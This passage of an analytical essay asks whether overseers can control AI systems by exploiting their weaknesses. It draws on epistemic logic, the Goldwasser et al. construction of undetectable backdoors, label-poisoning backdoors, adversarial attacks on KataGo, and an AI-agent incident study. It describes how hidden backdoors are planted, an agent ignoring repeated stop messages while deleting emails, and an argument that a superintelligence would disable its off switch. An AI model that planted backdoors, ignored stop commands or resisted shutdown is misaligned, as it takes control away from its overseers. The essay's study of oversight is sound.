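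Even if a system were obviously incoherent, overseers would learn from this only that they need to act. Sohl-Dickstein also remarked that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, and suggested a rough formula for how effectively an agent pursues an objective: its total capability times the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. By this formula, a system could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. To take invented numbers, an agent with a capability of 10 and a coherent fraction of 0.8 scores 8, while a successor with a capability of 100 and a coherent fraction of 0.3 scores 30.

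Several critics concluded that coherence is the wrong thing to look at. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Lauro Langosco proposed asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment, arguing that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it is coherent. Another commenter, Gwern, noted that people behave far less consistently than amoebas, yet kill them all the time by washing their hands or pouring bleach down a drain, mostly without noticing. Kraus makes a similar point about the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, Kraus expects it would still gather the means to do so.

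These arguments show that incoherence does not make a powerful system safe, but it may still make a difference. A system that cannot stick to a plan probably has more trouble evading its overseers for weeks. In the same discussion, Gwern considered the more modest claim that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. Nobody knows how large that reduction is, or whether estimates of an agent's power already include it. According to Kraus, Sohl-Dickstein called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk.

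An overseer can overcome random errors in obeying a stop command more easily than systematic ones. If an agent ignores one command in ten at random, and each attempt is independent, sending the command three times leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that it ignores them all. If the agent ignores every command of a certain kind, repeating the command achieves nothing. Yue's four messages to OpenClaw may have failed for this reason. So the systematic errors that are easiest to exploit are also, when they affect the stop command, the hardest to overcome by repetition. Repeating a command also takes time, and an agent that is deleting emails can do lasting harm between the first attempt and the second.

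## Knowing that a weakness exists and knowing what it is

A weakness that can be triggered reliably and has a useful effect helps overseers only if they know what triggers it. Someone who argues that people can control an AI system because it makes errors may have a good general reason to believe that it has a weakness, for example that every system this complex has had one. That reason supports the claim that overseers know some action would work. But control requires a specific action that they know would work. The argument treats these two claims as the same because they are worded so similarly.

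### A game with a hidden number

Belardinelli (2014), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, distinguishes the two claims with a small game. Player A secretly picks 0 or 1. Player B then picks 0 or 1 and wins if the numbers differ. B knows from the rules that there is a winning move whatever A has picked, but cannot tell which move it is.

In logical notation, K_B means "B knows that" and ∃y means "there is a move y such that". Without the symbols for A's choice and the order of turns, Belardinelli's two formulas are:

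- K_B ∃y (B wins by playing y). B knows that some move wins. This is true.
- ∃y K_B (B wins by playing y). There is some move that B knows will win. This is false.

In this logic, players know something if it holds in every situation that they cannot tell apart from the real one. B faces two such situations, one in which A picked 0 and one in which A picked 1. B has a winning move in each, so K_B ∃y holds, but no single move wins in both, so ∃y K_B does not. Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Belardinelli notes that *de dicto* knowledge of a strategy does not guarantee that a player can carry it out.

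The single plan "pick the opposite of A's number" would win in both situations. Strictly speaking, Belardinelli's formal definitions allow this plan, because they let a strategy depend on the whole state of the game, including the hidden number. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017), in *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, rule it out by requiring players with limited information to act the same way in any two situations that look the same to them. "Send the system whatever input makes it crash" breaks this rule too. The action it describes would work, but overseers who do not know the input cannot carry it out.

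Jamroga and colleagues also distinguish two senses of ability. Players have objective ability if they have a strategy that wins from the actual situation. They have subjective ability only if one strategy wins from every situation they consider possible. When A has picked 0, B has the objective ability to win, by playing 1, but not the subjective ability. Jamroga and colleagues prefer the subjective sense for card games, where a player wants a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. Overseers of a flawed system may well have the objective ability to exploit it, but they need the subjective ability when they have to choose an action.

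Subjective ability does not require full information. In another example from Jamroga and colleagues, a coercer wants a voter to choose candidate 1 but cannot watch the vote. Afterwards, the voter can hand over proof of the vote or refuse. The coercer punishes everyone who does not hand over proof of a vote for candidate 1, so the voter either obeys or is punished. The coercer does not need to know how a voter who refused voted. Similarly, someone can cut the power to a computer without knowing what has gone wrong inside it. Overseers with a working power switch do not need the system to have a weakness, but those who hope to use a weakness instead must know which one it is.

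### The safe with 10,000 combinations

How useful *de dicto* knowledge is depends on the time and the number of tries available. Suppose a person knows that one of a safe's 10,000 possible combinations opens it, and needs ten seconds to try each one. With about 28 hours, the person can try them all and is certain to open the safe. One hour allows 360 tries, which gives a 3.6% chance. If the safe locks for good after three wrong tries, the chance is 0.03%.

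For overseers, the hour corresponds to the intervention window, the time between the first sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. A later section covers how long these windows last.

The number of possibilities can also make a search look harder than it is. If the safe had a four-digit combination and clicked at each correct digit, the person could find the digits one at a time. This would take at most 40 tries, or less than seven minutes. People searching for flaws in software often get similar clues, because a failed attempt may show that they are getting closer.

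### What it means to be able

A person who opens the safe by a lucky guess was, in a sense, able to open it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the philosopher Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. People have the simple ability to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. Intentional ability also requires some control over the result. Philosophers disagree about how much control this takes, and Mandelkern has objected to the idea that "able" has the simple sense at all. Overseers don't need to settle this dispute, because a lucky guess is too unreliable to count as control whatever "able" means.

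The encyclopedia also separates general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, but one who is miles from any court without equipment has only the general ability. Summer Yue had the general ability to kill the processes on her Mac mini all along, but lacked the specific ability while she had only her phone. Similarly, engineers who could find a system's weakness in a few months have at most a general ability to exploit it, so they cannot exploit it now.

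The same distinction applies to knowing how to do something. According to the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, a person knows how to do something if they know that some way is a way for them to do it. "Some way" is ambiguous here, as it is in the number game. B knows that some way of playing wins, but would know how to win only if "some way" meant a particular move that B could pick out.

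Even know-how in this stricter sense may not be enough. The encyclopedia describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but still seems to know how to ski and could teach it. An overseer is in much the same position if they know which message would crash an agent but have no working way to send it.

### AlphaGo and the chimpanzees

In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence. He compares switching it off to beating the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

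The comparison is a good reply to the inference that people can control an AI system because it makes errors. AlphaGo's opponent can see the whole board and may play any legal move. If AlphaGo's play has a flaw, some sequences of moves will exploit it. "Put stones on the right squares" accurately describes all those sequences but doesn't help anyone choose a move. Telling overseers to use the system's weakness, without naming one, likewise doesn't help them choose what to do.

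The comparison fits an off switch less well. Go players do not know which moves would win, but overseers usually know where the switch is. Russell is pessimistic because he expects a superintelligence to foresee any attempt to switch it off and take steps to prevent it, since it would fail at its objective if it were switched off. Overseers would then know what to do but be unable to do it, because the switch would no longer work. AlphaGo could not stop its opponent from moving, since the rules of Go guarantee the opponent a turn. The people who ran AlphaGo could also have ended any game by shutting down its computer, without knowing a single good move. The analogy therefore makes a system that has not tampered with its switch look harder to stop than it is. The section on errors about goals and the off switch discusses whether a system would tamper with it.

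People can sometimes find the right squares. Researchers found a way to beat KataGo, another superhuman Go program, as the next section describes.

*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) summarises a TED talk in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the other comparison. "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity?" Bostrom asked, according to IBTimes' *AI expert Nick Bostrom*. He answered that humans are an "intelligent adversary" who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

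Chimpanzees and humans are a counterexample to the inference that humans can control an AI system because it is fallible. People make mistakes every day and have severe weaknesses, such as dying within minutes without air, but this has not given chimpanzees control over them.

But chimpanzees are in a much worse position than an AI system's overseers. Player B knows that a winning move exists, while chimpanzees presumably have no idea that humanity might have an off switch, and they did not design humans. The developers of an AI system can install a switch before they turn it on, read its internal numbers and experiment on copies. The analogy shows that a fallible species can be beyond the control of a less intelligent one, but it leaves open how far the overseers' advantages would compensate for being less intelligent than the AI system. Bostrom concluded only that people "should not be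 confident that we have this under control".

He also raised the difficulty that people may come to depend on a system, and asked where the off switch to the internet is. Even overseers who understood such a system completely might find no single action that would stop it without unacceptable consequences.

### A weakness that no feasible search can find

Developers who can read a system's internals may still be unable to find a weakness in it, however hard they search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

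In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a program that approves or refuses loans. The firm is dishonest and plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever decision they want by changing a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount. The program does as well on ordinary applications as one trained honestly, so the bank's accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

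A simple backdoor of this kind divides the numbers in an application into n groups. It checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even, and opens if all n results match a secret pattern. A random application has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching, or about one in a trillion when n is 40. Someone who knows the pattern can make any application match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. However, the pattern is part of the program, so a bank employee who reads it closely can use the backdoor too.

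Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem for the dishonest firm with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature with the public key alone. The firm puts only the public key into the program, which then works as follows:

1. It reads one part of each application as a message and another part as a signature.
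2. If the signature is valid for that message, it gives the decision that the message requests.
3. Otherwise it runs the original loan program.

An expert at the bank might find the signature check and so learn that the program has a backdoor. The expert would know that a valid signature triggers it but could not produce one. This is detailed *de dicto* knowledge, but it doesn't let the bank trigger the backdoor.

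The theorem behind this construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. If they do exist, any training procedure can be backdoored so that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered program and the original differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Examples of triggering inputs would not help anyone construct new ones, although the bank could reuse an example it had caught.

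A second theorem covers backdoors that are better hidden. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, comes from a random number generator. The firm follows the training procedure except that it draws these weights from a source that only looks random. The source contains a secret direction, and adding the key to an input flips the network's answer. No efficient algorithm can tell this network from one trained honestly, even with all the weights and training data, so the bank would not learn that it had a weakness. This backdoor is easier to copy, though, because the key is the difference between an altered input and its original, and anyone with one such pair can work it out.

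The second theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points that are unusually close together.

### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

Nobody has proved either assumption, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems helped overturn or weaken several related beliefs. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, says that the new algorithm is only somewhat faster than exponential and gives nothing new for many other hard problems. The algorithm is far too slow to count as efficient, and one-way functions have to resist only efficient algorithms. One-way functions would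 be impossible if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), from November, lists whether P equals NP among the questions AI has not solved.

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Others might now be able to use a backdoor that relied on an affected signature scheme. The theorem still holds because it needs only some one-way function, and a dishonest firm could switch to a different scheme. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

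The lattice assumption came closer to being broken. In November Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes cryptography more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only for lattices of extremely large degree, a measure of size, and that the standards use much smaller ones. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have such a pattern. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by the cryptographers' group CIRG, says Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. It adds that other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical basis of cryptography that uses unstructured lattices.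 As of early December 2026, neither assumption has been broken.

The December announcement also illustrates the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A cautious cryptographer would have said for years that widely used schemes might contain undiscovered flaws, but that belief alone did not enable anyone to break them. The companies found specific flaws when they tested unreleased models. A search that is infeasible today may therefore succeed with better tools. Goldwasser (2026) welcomes such attempts because stress-testing makes cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

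Goldwasser and colleagues proved their theorems about backdoors that a skilled adversary plants. The theorems refute the general claim that overseers can find and use any weakness with enough effort. They don't show that ordinary weaknesses are hard to find, because no one is hiding most of AI systems' errors. The researchers note that anyone can potentially exploit the naturally occurring inputs that fool a classifier.

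The bank can also protect itself without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to many copies of an application, running the program on each copy, and averaging the results. This disables any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the program less accurate, and a firm that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

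### Searching in advance

Overseers can look for a system's weaknesses before an emergency. A person who spends 28 hours trying combinations on a safe beforehand can write down the one that works and later open the safe in ten seconds. The search turns *de dicto* knowledge, that some weakness exists, into *de re* knowledge of what it is. The people who beat KataGo searched in this way. The search requires a copy of the system and enough trials, and the system must stay the same.

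A copy of the system lets overseers make it fail without doing harm. Developers have copies of their own models, but a customer who uses a model over the internet usually has to experiment on the live service. The copy must also resemble the real system in the respects that matter. Yue's toy inbox was such a test, but it was too small to reveal the weakness.

The number of trials needed to find a failure depends on how rare its trigger is. If one input in a million triggers the failure, overseers who pick inputs at random need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. At ten seconds per trial, that takes 347 days with one copy of the system, or a little over eight hours with a thousand copies. For the odd-or-even backdoor with 100 groups, extra copies do not help someone who cannot read the program. A million copies that each tried a million inputs per second would need around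 40 billion years, on average, to find the pattern.

Clues can make a weakness much easier to find. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of training examples. These labels teach the model to misbehave whenever an input meets a secret condition. Because the model has to learn that condition from the examples, a defender who has the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by rerunning the training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. The result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors enter through the weights or the random numbers instead of the labels.

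However, Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the weights does not provide them. Kaneko writes that in practice these examples come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from investigations after an incident. Overseers who have only the investigations can't learn what triggers the failure until after it has happened.

Finally, what overseers learn about a weakness has to remain true until they need it. If the safe chose a new combination at random after every wrong try, 10,000 tries would have only a 63% chance of opening it. If it chose a new one the night after the search, the written note would be useless. AI agents change often, through new models, new instructions and updates to the software around them. The new stop phrases in OpenClaw helped overseers, but an update can also remove a weakness they had planned to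 use, and they may not find out until they try to use it.

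## A weakness found and used in superhuman Go programs

The best-known successful search for a weakness was in KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo, and people then learned to use the second program's strategy without a computer's help.

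The researchers knew that KataGo must have weak spots, because no computer can play Go perfectly. But they thought these might be "quite hard to find", because KataGo learns by playing against itself, which tends to remove the easy ones. In the previous section's terms, they had *de dicto* knowledge of a winning strategy and needed *de re* knowledge. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaws they later found.

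### How the attack works on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

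In the cyclic attack, the attacking program, or adversary, first builds a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring in one move. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but misses them, according to the researchers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

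KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests a cause of this weakness in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026. Some eyes are false, which means they don't protect the group. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four diagonal points around it. This rule works for ordinary groups, but if a group loops back on itself, an eye that looks false may be real. Such groups are rare in KataGo's practice games, so its neural network seems to apply the ordinary rule to them. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

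### How the researchers found it

KataGo's network picks out promising moves and estimates who will win. The program then searches possible continuations, and more search steps make it stronger. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position into KataGo's network and read its output, but had no access to its weights. The adversary also searched ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

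The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo. The researchers first matched it with an early version, which they could do because KataGo's whole training history is public. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they gave it a stronger version to play or let KataGo search longer.

The researchers first found a different weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. Training this attack took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attack worked only if KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. When they repeated the training against this version, the adversary learned the cyclic attack.

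Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 days of graphics chip (GPU) time, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps per move, which take over an hour on high-end home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of games. It played only 50 games at that setting, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

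The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by setting up the one kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

### From the program to human players

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

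Other people used the attack against the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. It did not always require an expert. A poster in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentioned that a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur level, had reported success with the attack.

The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it to each opponent.

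### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions. Within months, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 steps.

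In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They tested later KataGo versions, which had trained on more ring positions. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and the network then learned to resist. Finally, they trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's at the time. A convolutional network processes the board mostly by combining neighbouring points, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.

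New attacks beat all three defences, though some worked only when the defending program did little searching. The first two rows of this table come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defending program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 10,000,000 | 72% |
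| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New "atari" ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New "atari" ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

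The atari attack took less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the program it beat, and the gift attack took 6%. The adversary from the last of the nine rounds took 26%.

Only the gift attack doesn't use a ring. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, after which KataGo would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, a KataGo developer reported that changing that rule does not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network had little opportunity to learn when it does.

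The same developer explained why training on rings had not removed the weakness. Rings differ in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in the state of the groups inside and around them, and these features combine in an enormous number of ways. Any one adversary probably finds one or two combinations that work and searches no further, so the others still work after training against that adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

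### Go programs in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu said KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because its developers have added many more examples. But Wu called the underlying problem "still unsolved", since nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions.

In mid-2026 KataGo's developers released a new network based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that analyses players' games with KataGo, mentions fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results for ring attacks. The defeats of Tseng and colleagues' transformer show that switching to a transformer is not enough by itself to remove the weakness. But that was a different and weaker program, so its defeats don't show how KataGo's new network would do. The win rates in the table date from 2022 to 2024, so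 they don't show the odds of beating KataGo today.

Humans can also beat KataGo without such an attack if they get a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, according to the South Korean newspaper report *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026). Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. That advantage is worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. In that game Shin planned to protect the lead by settling much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin needed a two-stone advantage to win by playing well, whereas Pelrine could use the ring attack to beat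 an older version of KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone advantage.

### What made the weakness usable

A weakness is usable if overseers can find it, trigger it and exploit it in time to get the effect they want. Players who wanted to win at Go could use the ring attack in this way, but they did so under conditions that overseers of an AI agent may not have.

KataGo stayed the same throughout each search, just as many companies leave a model's weights unchanged between releases. However, an attack may not work on the next release. An adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, even before KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. Overseers of a frequently updated agent face the same difficulty. Tseng and colleagues suggest using this as a defence, by updating a program while attackers are still learning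 to beat it.

The researchers could also query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. An agent's developers can usually do this too, but an agent that is already running has accumulated messages, files and half-finished work that a fresh copy lacks. In Go, the position and the preceding moves are enough to recreate the situation. Pelrine beat bots that the team had never trained against, which suggests that having a copy matters more for finding a weakness than for using it. Overseers might likewise find a weakness in one model and use it on a closely related one, if they understood how the weakness worked.

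The adversary lost many games early in training, but those losses used only computing time, and KataGo carried nothing over from one game to the next. An agent that is deleting files might delete more during each failed attempt to stop it. An agent that keeps notes between sessions, as OpenClaw does, might also react differently the second time.

The adversary could set up the trigger through legal moves, one stone at a time, on a board that KataGo had to play on. Overseers can exploit an agent's weakness only through input it takes in, such as a message or a web page, and the agent may have stopped reading their messages.

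Every game ended with a score, so the training program could measure at once whether the adversary was improving. Overseers can check almost as quickly whether an agent has stopped. Checking that it stopped without corrupting a database or leaving another copy running takes longer, too long to do after every trial in a search that needs thousands of them.

If an agent acts only once, for example by making a single large payment, its overseers can learn only from copies of it. A method that worked in 97% of rehearsals would still be useful if the real event resembled them. The atari attack shows how much that resemblance can matter. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps per move and 4% at 4,096, so someone who practised at the lower setting and then played a single game at the higher one would almost certainly have lost.

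This search would also have taken too long to start after the trouble began. The original ring attack took 2,223 GPU days, so even a thousand GPUs sharing the work perfectly would have needed more than two days, whereas Summer Yue sent her four messages to OpenClaw over three minutes.

### Beating KataGo and controlling it

The ring attack makes KataGo lose but does not give anyone control of it. The attacker influences some of KataGo's moves by drawing it into building a ring, but cannot use the attack to make KataGo stop, resign on request or play a different style in the next game. The attack does not change the program itself.

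People control KataGo without exploiting its flaws. Its developers decide what it trains on, and anyone who runs it can limit its search or close the program. In the match against Shin, the organisers gave KataGo 20 seconds per move and barred it from calculating while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that.

The attack also gives no particular advantage to the people in charge of a program. Pelrine used it on a public server to beat a KataGo bot that somebody else operated, presumably against the operator's wishes. Knowing the weakness let him beat the bot but didn't let him switch it off, as its operator could have done at any time.

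An AI agent with access to email accounts and databases keeps that access after it blunders at a task, and the blunder itself may do damage. Making such an agent fail therefore may not prevent harm. If an AI system could harm people only by winning a contest with rules as fixed as those of Go, making it lose would prevent the harm, and nobody would need to command it.

### Whether people could ever find such a flaw

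The Go attacks are evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's flat "No" to the question of whether people could exploit a superintelligence's critical weakness. KataGo was far better at Go than any human, yet it had a flaw that novices can easily learn to avoid. This was also not one of the human-looking flaws that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss in their reply.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because such flaws seemed relatively easy to remove there. The program is already much better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the researchers knew which weakness to fix first. They concluded that it would probably be even harder to make systems robust in open-ended tasks.

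Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that KataGo can only play Go. It cannot detect that it keeps losing to rings or redesign its own training, whereas a superintelligence might do both. Experiments on Go programs cannot show how much this important difference matters. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attacks make it more plausible that a very capable system would have a serious flaw that people could find, at least with a program to help them search. They don't show that people would find such a flaw in any particular system before they needed it.

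Even a flaw that people have found may not last. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, KataGo could take too many resources to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a full defence possible. Developers have good reason to keep working on a defence, because strangers can use a weakness like this one as easily as overseers can.

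## What overseers need in order to act on an error in time

The researchers who beat KataGo could search for as long as they liked, because the program did no harm in the meantime. People overseeing a working AI agent often see an error only after it has begun to do damage. Even if they fully understand the error, their intervention must still reach the system and change its behaviour before the damage is complete.

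*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To do so, they must understand enough to recognise when to intervene and have enough influence over the system to act. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans, for example, a radiologist must be able to recognise that the software has missed a bleed and correct the report.

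Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls review and intervention inseparable for the same reason. Herrmann wants systems to show people the part of a process that matters, suggest what they could do about it, and let them start and end an intervention quickly. An intervention can be smaller than an emergency stop. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while a group of small children walks past, or briefly take over the steering to keep the car off the ground around a tree.

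To act on an error, overseers need monitoring, access, authority, enough time, and the willingness to accept the losses from stopping the system. Neither framework includes the system's errors among the things that enable people to intervene.

### The timing condition

An intervention succeeds only if it fits into the intervention window, between the first sign of a failure and the point of no return:

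time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the system + time to take effect < intervention window

Better monitoring helps overseers notice an error sooner. Deciding to stop the system takes longer if nobody is sure who has the authority, or if stopping it is expensive. How quickly overseers can then reach the system depends on their access to it. Cutting the power stops the system at once, but an agent asked to finish its current step keeps running until that step is done.

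An overseer who rarely checks on an agent gains little from being able to stop it faster. Suppose an overseer has 20 minutes to correct an error and needs five of them to respond after noticing it. The overseer then has to check the agent's log within 15 minutes of the error's start. If errors start at random times, an overseer who checks once an hour has a 25% chance of doing so. Cutting the response time to one minute raises the chance only to about 32%, but checking every 15 minutes raises it to 100%, even with the five-minute response.

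When harm builds up gradually, an overseer who steps in late can still prevent some of it. If an agent is deleting files one after another, for example, stopping it saves the files that remain. With a single irreversible action, the overseer has to stop it before it takes effect. If the harm itself is the first sign of the failure, even an immediate reaction comes too late to prevent that harm.

Gaube and colleagues also describe systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. This can prevent future failures but comes too late to stop the current one.

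Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people can recognise dangerous processes and "act while effective intervention remains possible". They point out that an AI system can make this difficult without surpassing humans in every field, if people deploy it widely enough or let it take part in important decisions.

### The Carnegie Mellon study of 695 incidents

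*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) classifies 695 incidents in which an AI agent failed in its dealings with people. The paper, from Carnegie Mellon University, is the largest collection of evidence on how people fail to act on an error in time.

The researchers started from two public collections of reported AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked these against the original news reports and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent. To find out what the search had missed, they read a random sample of 280 of the other records, and 23 of them qualified. At that rate, the search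 missed roughly 230 incidents. None of the 23 required a new category.

Two of the researchers developed 12 categories of failure from the incidents, revising them more than 16 times. They then coded 139 incidents independently to see whether they agreed. Their agreement for the categories was between 0.74 and 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

They also coded each incident as low or high autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each of the agent's contributions, as in a chat. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the person only delegates the task, approves proposals or looks at results. Of the 695 incidents, 453 were low and 242 high. Four of the categories concern what happened once something had gone wrong:

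| What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but people had no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| People could not undo the harm or get it put right | 42 | 22 | 20 |

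An incident can belong to several categories, so the rows do not add up to a number of incidents.

Undetected errors are the largest group. Lovable, a tool that builds websites, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Because the error was systematic, it would have been easy to reproduce, but that didn't help anyone who hadn't noticed it.

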